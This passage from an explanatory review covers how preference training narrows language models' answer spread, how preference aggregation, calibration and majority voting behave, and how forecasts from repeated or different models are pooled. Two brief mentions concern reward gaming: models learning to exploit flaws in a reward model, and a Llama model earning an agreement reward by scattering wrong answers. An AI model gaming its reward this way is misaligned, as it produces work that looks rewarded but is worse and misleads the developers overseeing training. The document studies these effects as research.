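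GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the training objective itself usually describes a narrow distribution, so even an algorithm that works perfectly will produce one. One of their two reasons is that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. When *b* is 0.001, their example of a weak penalty, a difference of 0.01 in reward multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

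The other reason applies when several answers earn the same reward, as when a program marks math solutions right or wrong. The formula then preserves the base model's ratios between the right answers. Suppose the base model solves a problem by one valid method 54 percent of the time, by another 6 percent of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. After ideal training with a weak penalty, the split between the methods is still 90 to 10. Reducing *b* further doesn't increase the rarer method's share of the right answers.

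The word "designed" is a little strong for this second case. The ideal model removes the errors and keeps the original 9 to 1 ratio between the valid methods, so it loses no variety among them, though it adds none. If training makes the ratio more extreme when the rewards are equal, the cause is something other than the ideal objective.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the contrary claim that the same formula proves a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Every answer the base model could give keeps some probability, so the trained model can never become completely deterministic. This is true, but the guarantee has little practical value, because the minority answer in the table's 80 to 20 split keeps a share of one in a million.

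### One score for everybody

The result about logarithmic pools requires the average of the raters' rewards. Standard RLHF instead fits one reward to all the comparisons together, usually without recording who made each choice.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and are mildly annoyed to read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. A minority would find it very valuable. A reward fitted to everybody's comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the information out.

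A numerical example shows how far this differs from averaging rewards. Suppose 80 percent of students choose other content over the grant information 70 percent of the time, and the remaining 20 percent choose the grant information 99.9 percent of the time. Overall, students choose the grant information in 44 percent of comparisons. If the base model gives both options equally often and *b* is 0.1, the trained chatbot gives the grant information 8 percent of the time.

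If we instead fit a reward to each student and average the rewards, the minority's strong preference outweighs the majority's weak one, and the chatbot would give the grant information 99.9 percent of the time. Mixing comparisons pools the students' choice probabilities linearly, while averaging rewards pools them logarithmically, by averaging their log-odds. When *b* is this small, the choice between the two methods determines which answer the chatbot almost never gives.

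With more than two answers, the fitted reward may not follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks answers by Borda count, which is how often an answer wins against the alternatives on average. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 percent of comparisons against each of the others, while B wins 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C, for an average of 70. The fitted reward is highest for B, and a base model that gives each answer equally often would, with a *b* of 0.1, end up giving B about 95 percent of the time. If C had been left out of the comparisons, the model would have ended up giving A 98 percent of the time.

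Siththaranjan and colleagues also find conditions under which the problem disappears. If individual preferences vary around the average independently and in the same way for every answer, the fitted reward ranks answers by average utility, meaning how much people benefit on average. But they prove that no method can always recover that ranking from such comparisons, even with unlimited data, because a comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them.

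Preference training can reverse even a unanimous preference. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that score a reply by adding up points for its features. It constructs a case where every rater prefers one reply to a nearly identical one, but the fitted model ranks them the other way round. This happens because the feature that separates the two replies also affects many other comparisons, which have more influence on its points. A reward model with limited features can therefore violate unanimity of this kind, which the linear and logarithmic pools always preserve.

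### Narrowing without pooling

When a model learns by imitating a teacher, the first derivation applies with the teacher in place of the authors. If one teacher always answers A, the model that minimizes log loss also always answers A. A base model that split 60/30/10 between A, B and C would then lose B and C without anybody having combined any opinions. The Olmo Think model had two teachers, so it is more accurate to say that imitation replaced a large panel of authors with a small one.

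Preference training also rarely reaches the optimum in the formula. Developers often stop early, partly because a model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. If the model in the 60 to 40 example gets halfway to the optimum on the log-odds scale, it gives A 88 percent of the time instead of 98. Xiao and colleagues reply that stopping early reduces the bias but can't remove it, because the target itself is biased.

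Training may also stop short on some questions more than others. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how this can happen in direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO measures a model's progress relative to its starting point. If the starting model strongly favored the reply that raters rejected, a modest shift away from it counts as progress, so the training signal weakens while the model still favors that reply. The formula describes the result that training moves toward, but it poorly predicts how much spread a particular assistant will have left.

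### Is RLHF good for the average user?

Even if preference training doesn't pool preferences faithfully, it might still serve people well on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, test this with a measure they call distortion. They take the average utility a developer could achieve if they knew everyone's true preferences, divide it by what a training method achieves, and look for the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that users in the worst case get half of what they could have had.

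In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number *s* describes how reliably people choose the answer they like better. If each person makes only one comparison and *s* is large, every method has a distortion of at least about *s*/2 in some situations. Nash learning from human feedback, which finds an answer distribution that no other would beat in head-to-head comparisons, achieves this limit. RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about *s*, and it can grow exponentially with *s* if the model must stay close to its base model.

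*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) defends RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". It shows that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the replies people compare and the replies the base model gives. If both come from the same distribution and training limits extreme rewards, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to *s*, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

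The condition is realistic for the standard procedure, in which raters compare replies from the same model that the KL penalty uses as its reference. It may fail when developers reuse comparisons of another model's replies. The defense therefore answers the most alarming version of the criticism, but a distortion proportional to *s* can still be large.

RLHF doesn't necessarily preserve a range of answers, because serving the average user can require narrowing that range. Suppose 60 percent of people get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, and the other 40 percent get the reverse. Always answering A gives an average utility of 0.60, while answering A 60 percent of the time gives only 0.52, so an assistant that maximizes average utility and must treat everyone alike would never answer B.

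An assistant that knows something about its users can do better. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee of Nash learning to many overlapping groups at once by letting the answer distribution depend on a user's groups. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. When group membership predicts little about what people want, the worst-case guarantee is no better than that of a single distribution for everybody.

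## Does a narrower spread make a model's confidence less trustworthy?

A narrower spread makes a model's confidence less trustworthy when agreement among its answers grows faster than their accuracy. Base models that answer directly are usually well calibrated, so if the most common answer makes up 60 percent of the samples, it is right about 60 percent of the time. Preference training and reinforcement learning often leave assistants overconfident. But a wide spread can mislead too, because base models that reason through easy math problems are right far more often than the low agreement among their answers would suggest.

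### Checking shares against the truth

A model's confidence is measured here as the share of its answers that match its most common one. In the running example, that is 60 percent for the base model and 100 percent for the assistant. We can't tell from one question whether that confidence is justified, so Nakkiran and colleagues compare confidence with accuracy over many questions. If the assistant is right on only 60 percent of the questions where all its answers agree, it is overconfident on them by 40 percentage points.

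This check covers only the leading answer. A model could pass it even if answers with a 30 percent share, like B, were rarely right. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect the shares of all the answers to be calibrated. When there are many possible answers, testing this would take an impractical amount of computation. A reader therefore has better grounds for treating A's 60 percent as a probability than for treating B's 30 percent as one.

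The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from four sets: grade-school math, competition-style math, trivia, and SimpleQA, a collection of factual questions chosen to be hard for older OpenAI models. Depending on the prompt, the models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or (for math only) after written reasoning. Each model answered up to 10,000 questions per set, 50 times each.

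Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in either a phrase or a sentence. Size made no clear difference. Models with under a billion parameters were less accurate, but their answers were also more scattered, so they were still well calibrated.

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. On competition-style math, the base version of Qwen3-14B had a calibration error (roughly, the average gap between share and accuracy) of 0.03 or less when it answered directly. The post-trained version's error ranged from 0.15 to 0.95, depending on the style of answer. An error of 0.95 means the model repeated a single wrong answer nearly every time it was asked a given question, and did so for nearly every question, so a problem with the answer format probably contributed.

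### Why predicting text leads to calibration

Nobody trains base models to be calibrated in this sense, but their training minimizes log loss, which punishes any mismatch between probabilities and frequencies. Suppose that on some group of questions a model gives its leading answer 70 percent, but that answer is right only 60 percent of the time. The model could do better by multiplying the probability of every text that gives the leading answer by 0.64 and then rescaling, which turns 70 percent into 60. Its average loss would fall by

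0.6 log(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind, based on the leading answer's share, would lower its loss. They then assume that training finds any such improvement that is easy to learn. They have proved only related, weaker claims for this step, so the full explanation is still partly conjecture.

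An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict its own answers, because it has to make the change one token at a time. Let *g* be the chance that the model ends up giving its leading answer if it writes a given token next. The adjustment multiplies that token's probability by 1 − 0.36*g* before rescaling. A token that commits the model to the leading answer gets a factor of 0.64, and one that rules the answer out gets a factor of 1. The model needs a good estimate of *g* from the first token on, but it doesn't need any information about which answer is right.

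That is easy for "What is the capital of France?" and hard for a long calculation. To test the idea, Nakkiran and colleagues took five sizes of Qwen base model and trained a small add-on for each style of answer. The add-on had to predict the spread of the model's answers from a grade-school math question alone. Where it predicted well, the model was well calibrated. The predictions were poor and the calibration errors large when the models reasoned in writing and when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

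The argument also applies only to questions that people usually answer correctly in writing. Nakkiran and colleagues note that it may fail on TruthfulQA, because a good predictor of human text will often assign a high probability to a common misconception. The underconfidence of linear pools is less of a problem here, because training scores the base model's own forecast and can correct it.

### What post-training changes

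Training with rewards lacks this safeguard. If only right answers are rewarded, a model gets the most reward by always giving the answer most likely to be right, whether its chance of being right is 95 percent or 35 percent. Single attempts then succeed more often, but the share of responses giving that answer rises to 100 percent in both cases. A KL penalty limits how much the model changes, but it isn't designed to keep it calibrated.

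Imitation does use log loss, so the argument for calibration still applies, but it applies to predicting the teacher's answers instead of the truth. If a teacher is wrong on 20 percent of questions and the student can predict every answer the teacher would give, the student will be 100 percent confident in its answers but right on only 80 percent of them.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model: the Mistral base model, a version trained by imitation, and a version trained by imitation and then on preference pairs with DPO. The preference-trained version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, though the comparison covers only one family of small models. *BaseCal* (2026) cites studies that found overconfidence after instruction tuning as well as after RLHF, so training by imitation can also make a model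 overconfident.

Researchers had known for some time that post-training could harm calibration, and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 helped make the problem widely known. The report plotted calibration on multiple-choice questions, and the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy much better than the post-trained model's did. The whole answer to such a question is a single token, A to D, so researchers can read the model's probabilities without drawing samples.

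How consistently an assistant answers may also depend on the question's wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, an older Meta model, on 1,000 trivia questions and 1,000 real search queries from the Natural Questions dataset. Each version answered each question 12 times, either from a single wording or twice from each of six paraphrases. The table shows how well the spread of the answers separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

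| Questions | Base, one wording | Base, six wordings | Chat, one wording | Chat, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 87.5 | 88.1 | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Search queries | 77.8 | 77.9 | 68.1 | 73.1 |

Paraphrasing hardly helped the base model, but it recovered about half of the chat model's deficit. Some of the chat model's uncertainty therefore appeared only when the wording changed. An assistant that answers A 100 times to one wording might answer B if the user rephrased the question. Raising the temperature also improved GPT-3.5's score but, unlike paraphrasing, reduced its accuracy.

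These scores measure ranking, not calibration. A model could rank its answers perfectly while every one of its shares was too high.

### What majority voting gains and discards

Base models lose their calibration when they reason in writing, and on grade-school math they become underconfident. For example, suppose a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and each of twelve different wrong answers 5 percent of the time. In 50 samples, the right answer will appear about 20 times and each wrong answer two or three times. The most common answer will almost always be right, even though a single attempt is right only 40 percent of the time.

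This is why voting became popular. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a vote over 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B, an early Google model, on grade-school math from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. The guide adds that accuracy keeps rising as the number of samples grows, but this holds only when the right answer is the most common one. If the right answer has a 40 percent share and one wrong answer has 45 percent, a single attempt is right 40 percent of the time, but the vote is right less often as samples are added, and eventually almost never.

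*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found many such mistakes when two small models answered hard science questions. Even on the questions where the samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time for a Qwen model and 28.6 percent for a Llama model. The Llama model did better on questions where its samples agreed least.

A vote reports only the winning answer, so an answer that won with 40 percent of the samples looks the same as one that won with 95 percent. This may not matter much on grade-school math when the model reasons before answering, since both answers are probably right. But when a base model answers trivia questions directly, the answer with 40 percent is probably wrong and the one with 95 percent is probably right. These shares are useful even when they aren't calibrated, but someone has to check how often answers with a given share were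 right on similar questions.

For AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, knowing whether several runs agree can be more useful than taking a majority vote. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points, because an early mistake often led several runs to the same wrong answer. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but the agents then answered only 54 to 62 percent of the questions.

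Reasoning makes agreement among a model's repeated answers less informative about the errors that remain. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two post-trained Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning, so nothing else differed. Each model answered every question eight times, and Althoubi calculated how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. On a set of 500 math problems, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 38 percent of the time without reasoning and 51 percent with it. The rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, across both models and five sets of questions.

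The increase also appeared in all nine comparisons that had enough questions on which both modes made at least two errors, so it wasn't just because reasoning left only the hardest questions unsolved. Karouzos and colleagues saw almost no change in spread when they made Olmo Think skip its reasoning, but they measured right and wrong answers together.

Althoubi found no clear overall loss in the usefulness of voting, although matching errors should make it less useful. Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from 37 to 14 percent. On the math problems, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. A user of a reasoning model therefore gets fewer wrong answers, but when the model is wrong, asking again is more likely to produce the same mistake.

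In principle, a vote could count confident attempts more heavily. Althoubi tried seven ways of doing this on eight models and five sets of questions, and none of the 280 combinations clearly beat a plain majority vote. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, did find a gain for one kind of training. They trained versions of a single Qwen assistant on the same math problems, by imitation or by rewards for right answers, and measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were.

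When only the most confident tenth of attempts could vote, the reward-trained model's accuracy rose from 57.4 to 62.8 percent, while the imitation-trained model's fell from 59.8 to 54.4. About half of the reward-trained model's gain came from one year's contest problems, so the gain may not generalize. Before the reward-trained model did any reasoning, its confidence was worse than chance at picking out the problems it would solve. Some useful information about uncertainty survived reward training, but it appeared only in the finished attempts.

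### Results for newer assistants

Recent commercial assistants can also give the same wrong answer consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1's most common answer made up 89 percent of its samples on average but was right only 48 percent of the time. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the average share was lower, at 82 percent, and accuracy was slightly higher, at 52 percent. At least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77 percent of cases, but the answer was still wrong in 48 percent of those cases, so strong agreement was a poor guide to whether GPT-4.1 was right.

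Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of three of Anthropic's Claude models, using 48 science questions and 10 samples each. Claude Opus 4.7's samples had an average agreement of 94 percent, and it was right on 58 percent of the questions. When at least 80 percent of its samples agreed, it was wrong 36 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These figures may exaggerate the overconfidence. Ding suspects that some of the questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, and GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models missed the same 6 of 46 questions. Some of the agreement also depended on the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's leading answer fell from 50 to 29 percent on a sample of 48 questions. The tests also included no base models, so they don't measure how much of the overconfidence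 came from post-training.

Several results for later models concern the confidence a model states, which may not match the spread of its answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always stated at least 90 percent confidence and averaged about 98 percent, but its answers were right 81 to 83 percent of the time. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates ranked the conjectures better than chance, scoring 0.71 where chance is 0.5.

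Calibration can improve from one assistant to the next. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had similar accuracy, at 75 and 76 percent, but calibration error fell from 0.141 to 0.069.

### Rewarding agreement only when it is right

A reward for right answers is the same whether the model makes eight different mistakes or the same one eight times. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second reward that distinguishes these two cases. The model answers each training question eight times. For a right answer, the second reward is the proportion of the other seven answers that agree with it, and for a wrong answer, it is the proportion that disagree.

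Suppose five of the eight answers are right, two make the same mistake and one makes a different mistake. Each right answer agrees with four of the other seven, so it earns 0.57 on top of the usual 1 for being right. The two matching mistakes earn 0.86 each, and the lone mistake earns 1. Training therefore favors right answers and discourages the repeated mistake more than the lone one.

The second reward doesn't work alone, because a model can earn it by scattering wrong answers. When Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model with only this reward, accuracy on the training task fell from 19 percent to about 3 percent. They therefore combined the two rewards and raised the weight on the second from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

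On hard questions, the final weight can reward a wrong answer more than a right one. A right answer that only one other sample shares earns 1 + 1.2/7, or about 1.17, while a lone wrong answer earns 1.2. This may be one reason the combined training raised the Llama model's accuracy on the training task to only 27 percent, while training with the reward for right answers alone raised it to 31 percent.

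Yu and colleagues trained three assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining several facts. They tested the assistants on new HotpotQA questions and three other sets of factual questions. The table gives the average calibration error over the four sets.

| Model | Before this training | Reward for right answers | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
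| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |

The combined training lowered the error on every set of questions, including those it hadn't used, and average accuracy stayed within 2 points of what the reward for right answers achieved. Confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. These gains held under most of the other confidence measures that Yu and colleagues tried.

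Yu and colleagues motivate the method by saying that rewarding only right answers harms calibration, but in their results, doing so changed the average error very little. Those results don't test post-training as a whole, because all three models were already assistants. The errors also aren't comparable with those of Nakkiran and colleagues, because Yu and colleagues calculate confidence from the whole spread of answers. Their formula gives a 60/30/10 split a confidence of 41 percent instead of 60.

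The method needs training questions with known answers, so researchers can't apply it directly to disputes about values. It also rewards wrong answers for being different, whether or not they are plausible. After such training, disagreement among the samples is a better warning that the model may be wrong, but B and C needn't be serious candidates. *BaseCal* uses signals from the base model to calibrate the assistant's confidence without retraining how it answers, but this requires access to the base model.

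## Does pooling a model's own forecasts beat asking once?

Averaging several forecasts from one model usually beats asking once, but the gain is small because the runs share many errors. A plain average has done better than having a model read all the forecasts and write its own estimate, except in some tests where that model could look up new evidence or had special training. Combining forecasts from different models can help more because the models share fewer errors.

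### Why the average is a safe choice

Suppose a model forecasts the same event twice and gives 60 percent and 90 percent. If the event happens, the two Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The average forecast, 75 percent, scores 0.0625, which is better by 0.0225. If the event doesn't happen, the two scores average 0.585 and the average forecast scores 0.5625, again better by 0.0225.

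The gain is the same either way because it depends only on how far apart the forecasts are. Both are 0.15 from their mean, and 0.15² is 0.0225. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use the general rule, which dates from 1994. If *m* is the mean of the forecasts *p*ᵢ and *y* is the outcome, then

(*m* − *y*)² = average of (*p*ᵢ − *y*)² − average of (*p*ᵢ − *m*)²

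The rule follows from writing each error *p*ᵢ − *y* as (*p*ᵢ − *m*) + (*m* − *y*), squaring it and taking the average. The cross term disappears because the differences from the mean add up to zero. The last term in the rule is a square, so the average forecast can never score worse than the individual forecasts do on average. It can still score worse than the best of them, as it does here if the event happens, but nobody knows beforehand which run will be the best.

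If a model gives the same probability every time, the last term is zero and pooling doesn't help. That is a loss only if the single forecasts haven't improved. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that searches the web and keeps a structured note, which it updates at each step with a probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding the note cut the typical spread among five runs from 9 percentage points to 3 on questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. Pooling could then add less, but the pooled forecasts still improved, from a Brier score of about 0.045 to about 0.025, because the single runs had become much more accurate.

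### Ten runs of one forecaster

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested several ways of combining forecasts from ten runs of a system developed at a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater. In each run, an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model searches the news, decides what to look up next and ends with a probability. The forecasts varied between runs because an agent might miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate.

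The table shows results on 498 questions from ForecastBench, an ongoing test that takes yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and public data such as share prices. The result for the single run is a range because two comparisons in the report give different figures for it.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182–0.1199 |
| A model picks the best of ten runs | 0.1191 |
| A model reads ten runs and writes one estimate | 0.1168 |
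| Mean of ten, without the highest and lowest | 0.1142 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| A model searches for evidence on the disagreements | 0.1125 |

The three kinds of average perform almost equally well. On a separate set of 1,610 questions, most of the benefit came from the first five runs, and increasing to 15 added little. This would be expected if the runs vary independently around the model's long-run average for each question. The error due to that variation shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of runs, so five runs remove 80 percent of it and ten remove 90 percent.

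By the same formula, if ten runs lower the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140, unlimited runs would lower it to an estimated 0.1135. Starting from 0.1199 instead gives almost the same limit. So even unlimited runs would leave about 95 percent of a single run's score. Some of that comes from the unpredictability of the events, and the rest from error that all the runs share.

### Written synthesis against arithmetic

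A model that read all ten forecasts and wrote one estimate did better than a single run but worse than the plain average. Alur and colleagues read its reasoning and found that the model gave too much weight to outliers. An unusual forecast often comes with an unusual argument, which can get more weight than one run in ten should. Having a model choose the best run was hardly better than picking one at random.

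The supervisor in the last row of the table listed the points on which the runs disagreed, searched for evidence on them, and then proposed a new forecast, along with how confident it was that the change was an improvement. The system used the new forecast only when that confidence was high and otherwise kept the plain mean. On 3.8 percent of the questions, the result was better than all ten runs. An average can never do that on a yes-or-no question, because it always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, so the supervisor must have added something that the runs lacked.

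That success may not carry over to other systems. In Murphy's preliminary tests on ForecastBench questions, a similar supervisor did worse than the plain mean. His version was given the reasoning from each run but not the probabilities, which may have affected the result.

Training can also help a model combine forecasts. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, worked with groups of related questions, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1 percent and whether the candidate will win by at least 5 percent. The second event can't be more likely than the first, but separate forecasts often imply that it is. The researchers trained a small model to revise the forecasts in each group together, using the probabilities and reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had produced for each question.

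The trained model improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for averaging ten runs on the original question. A model without this training made the score 4.0 percent worse. Without the reasoning, the trained model's gain fell to 2.7 percent. The reasoning therefore contained useful information that the numbers did not, but the model needed training to use it.

These results suggest that a model blending 60 answers of A, 30 of B and 10 of C into one text may give C far more than a tenth of the weight. A program can count the answers exactly, so it makes sense to have it set the weights and use the model to explain why the answers differ. The evidence comes from yes-or-no forecasts, though, and nobody can average essays in the same way.

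Averaging can also hide a dissenting forecast that has a good reason behind it. One of Murphy's questions was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The average of five runs was 57 percent, and the answer turned out to be no. Four runs missed that the site uses fixed map images, which take a long time to update. The fifth took this into account and gave 28 percent. Its Brier score was 0.08, against 0.32 for the average.

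### Do models hedge towards 50 percent?

Alur and colleagues also report that language models are too cautious when they state probabilities. A model may give 60 percent to an event that should get 85, and 95 percent to one that is practically certain because "unexpected things might happen". Changing the prompt did little to fix this.

Their remedy is Platt scaling, which multiplies a forecast's log-odds by one number and can add another. It is the same as extremizing when the multiplier is above one and nothing is added. They used a multiplier of √3, the factor that Neyman and Roughgarden's guarantee approaches for large groups. It turns 60 percent into 67, 80 into 92 and 95 into 99.4. Applying it to the mean of ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than the averaging had produced. The median superforecaster scored 0.1110 on the same questions, not a statistically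 significant difference.

Alur and colleagues suspect that RLHF causes the hedging, but they didn't test a base model. Their own results give a reason for doubt, because extremizing also improved the pooled forecasts of human superforecasters, where RLHF played no part. The best extremizing factor was 1.72 for the superforecasters and 2.27 for the AI system, so the AI system may have been more cautious, but both factors were chosen with hindsight.

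Later models don't clearly need the correction. When Yuan and colleagues applied the same factor of √3 to GPT-5.1's forecasts, the Brier score got 1.7 percent worse. Murphy found no clear gain from Platt scaling with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although an earlier test with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had shown a small one. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), averaging three runs of Claude Sonnet 4 improved its score only from 0.146 to 0.143, while Platt scaling improved it to 0.129. An improvement from Platt scaling doesn't by itself show that a model was hedging, because the fitted multiplier can be below one, which pulls forecasts towards 50 percent.

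*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that models are overconfident forecasters. Five models answered 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi without searching for news. The most striking result was a calibration error of 0.395 for GPT-5.2, but the prompt asked for the probability of "yes", and GPT-5.2 probably gave its confidence in its own yes-or-no answer instead. It gave a number below 50 only once, although 60 percent of the events didn't happen. When its number was above 90, the event happened about a third of the time, but its answer was right about 72 percent of the time. If so, it averaged 80 percent confidence and 65 percent accuracy, which is still overconfident, but by 15 points instead of 40.

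Claude Opus 4.5 used the whole scale, so its numbers are easier to interpret. Events it gave less than a 10 percent chance happened 19 percent of the time, and events it gave more than a 90 percent chance happened 70 percent of the time. Extremizing those forecasts would have made them worse. Perhaps the results conflict because Alur and colleagues' agents had found good evidence but adjusted their forecasts too little, while the models in Nel's test had little evidence and were still too sure.

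A model that hedges its stated probabilities can also show the overconfidence that researchers find when they count its answers, because a stated probability and a share of samples are different quantities. Suppose a model puts an event at 60 percent in each of 100 runs. If we ask it only for "yes" or "no", it could reasonably answer "yes" all 100 times, since that is the more likely outcome. If such events happen 85 percent of the time, the model is underconfident by 25 points when measured by its stated probability and overconfident by 15 points when measured by its share of "yes" answers.

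Agreement among stated probabilities is little evidence of how certain the event is. A hundred forecasts of 60 percent agree exactly, but they describe an event that could easily go either way. Murphy tested whether disagreement among runs was a reason for more caution by moving the pooled forecast towards 50 percent when the runs differed. The version that did best on held-out questions made no such adjustment.

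### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

The guarantee for the average forecast applies to the linear pool, but as Murphy points out, the proof doesn't work for the logarithmic pool. Suppose two runs give 1 and 60 percent, and the event happens. Picking a run at random gives an expected Brier score of 0.57. The linear pool is 30.5 percent and scores 0.48. The logarithmic pool, which averages the log-odds, is 11 percent and scores 0.79, worse than picking at random.

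Such cases are rare among repeated runs of one model, whose forecasts are usually closer together. Murphy's system also limits each submitted forecast to between 2 and 98 percent, so no run can come close to a veto. On 400 ForecastBench questions, the logarithmic pool gave a small but inconsistent improvement over the linear pool. In tests by Alur and colleagues, extremizing gave 0.1076 with the linear pool and 0.1085 with the logarithmic pool. For repeated runs, the choice of formula has mattered much less than whether to extremize.

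Murphy does give one practical argument for log-odds. Suppose four runs give 95 percent and a fifth fails, say from a network error, and the system records 50 percent for it. The linear pool falls to 86 percent, but the logarithmic pool falls only to about 91. On the log-odds scale, 50 percent is zero, so the failed run pulls the average toward zero without adding evidence against the event. But leaving out the failed run would give 95 percent with either formula. The system should record which runs failed, because both formulas treat a failure entered as 50 percent the same as an actual forecast of 50 percent.

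### Pooling different models

An obvious next step is to pool forecasts from different models. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), an early attempt, pooled 12 models' forecasts on questions from a Metaculus tournament with 925 human forecasters. The pooled forecasts were about as accurate as the human crowd's.

Aitchison and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, looked for the best way to combine five forecasts per question, drawn from a choice of five models, by testing the possible combinations on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. They used a scale on which always answering 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, while leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less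 than 0.1, since each could largely replace the other. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts were less like the others'.

The experiment is less conclusive about repeated runs than it seems. The researchers allowed at most three forecasts from any model, so they never tested five forecasts from the best model. They also used the same 113 questions to choose the best combination and to score it, and they report no confidence intervals.

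*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of a harder question, whether two weaker models can beat a stronger one that isn't in the pool. The researchers used past ForecastBench forecasts from 70 models, arranged in 16 overlapping groups of models that had answered the same questions. In each group, they paired up all the models that scored worse than the best one, for 1,121 pairs in total. They fitted weights for each pair on half of the questions and scored the pairs on the other half.

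| Way of pooling two weaker models | Groups with a pair that matched or beat the best model | Share of all pairs that did so | Share of pairs that did at least as well as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, fitted weights | 11 of 16 | 28% | 96% |
| Logarithmic, fitted weights | 8 of 16 | 7% | 91% |
| Linear, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 6% | 66% |
| Logarithmic, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 5% | 61% |

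The first column of results uses a lenient standard, because a group contained 70 pairs on average and only one had to succeed. The second column is more relevant to someone who has to choose a pair in advance. The 28 percent there is still impressive, since the models were all individually worse than the one they had to beat. Larger pools didn't help much. With fitted linear weights, 12 groups succeeded with three models and 11 with four or five.

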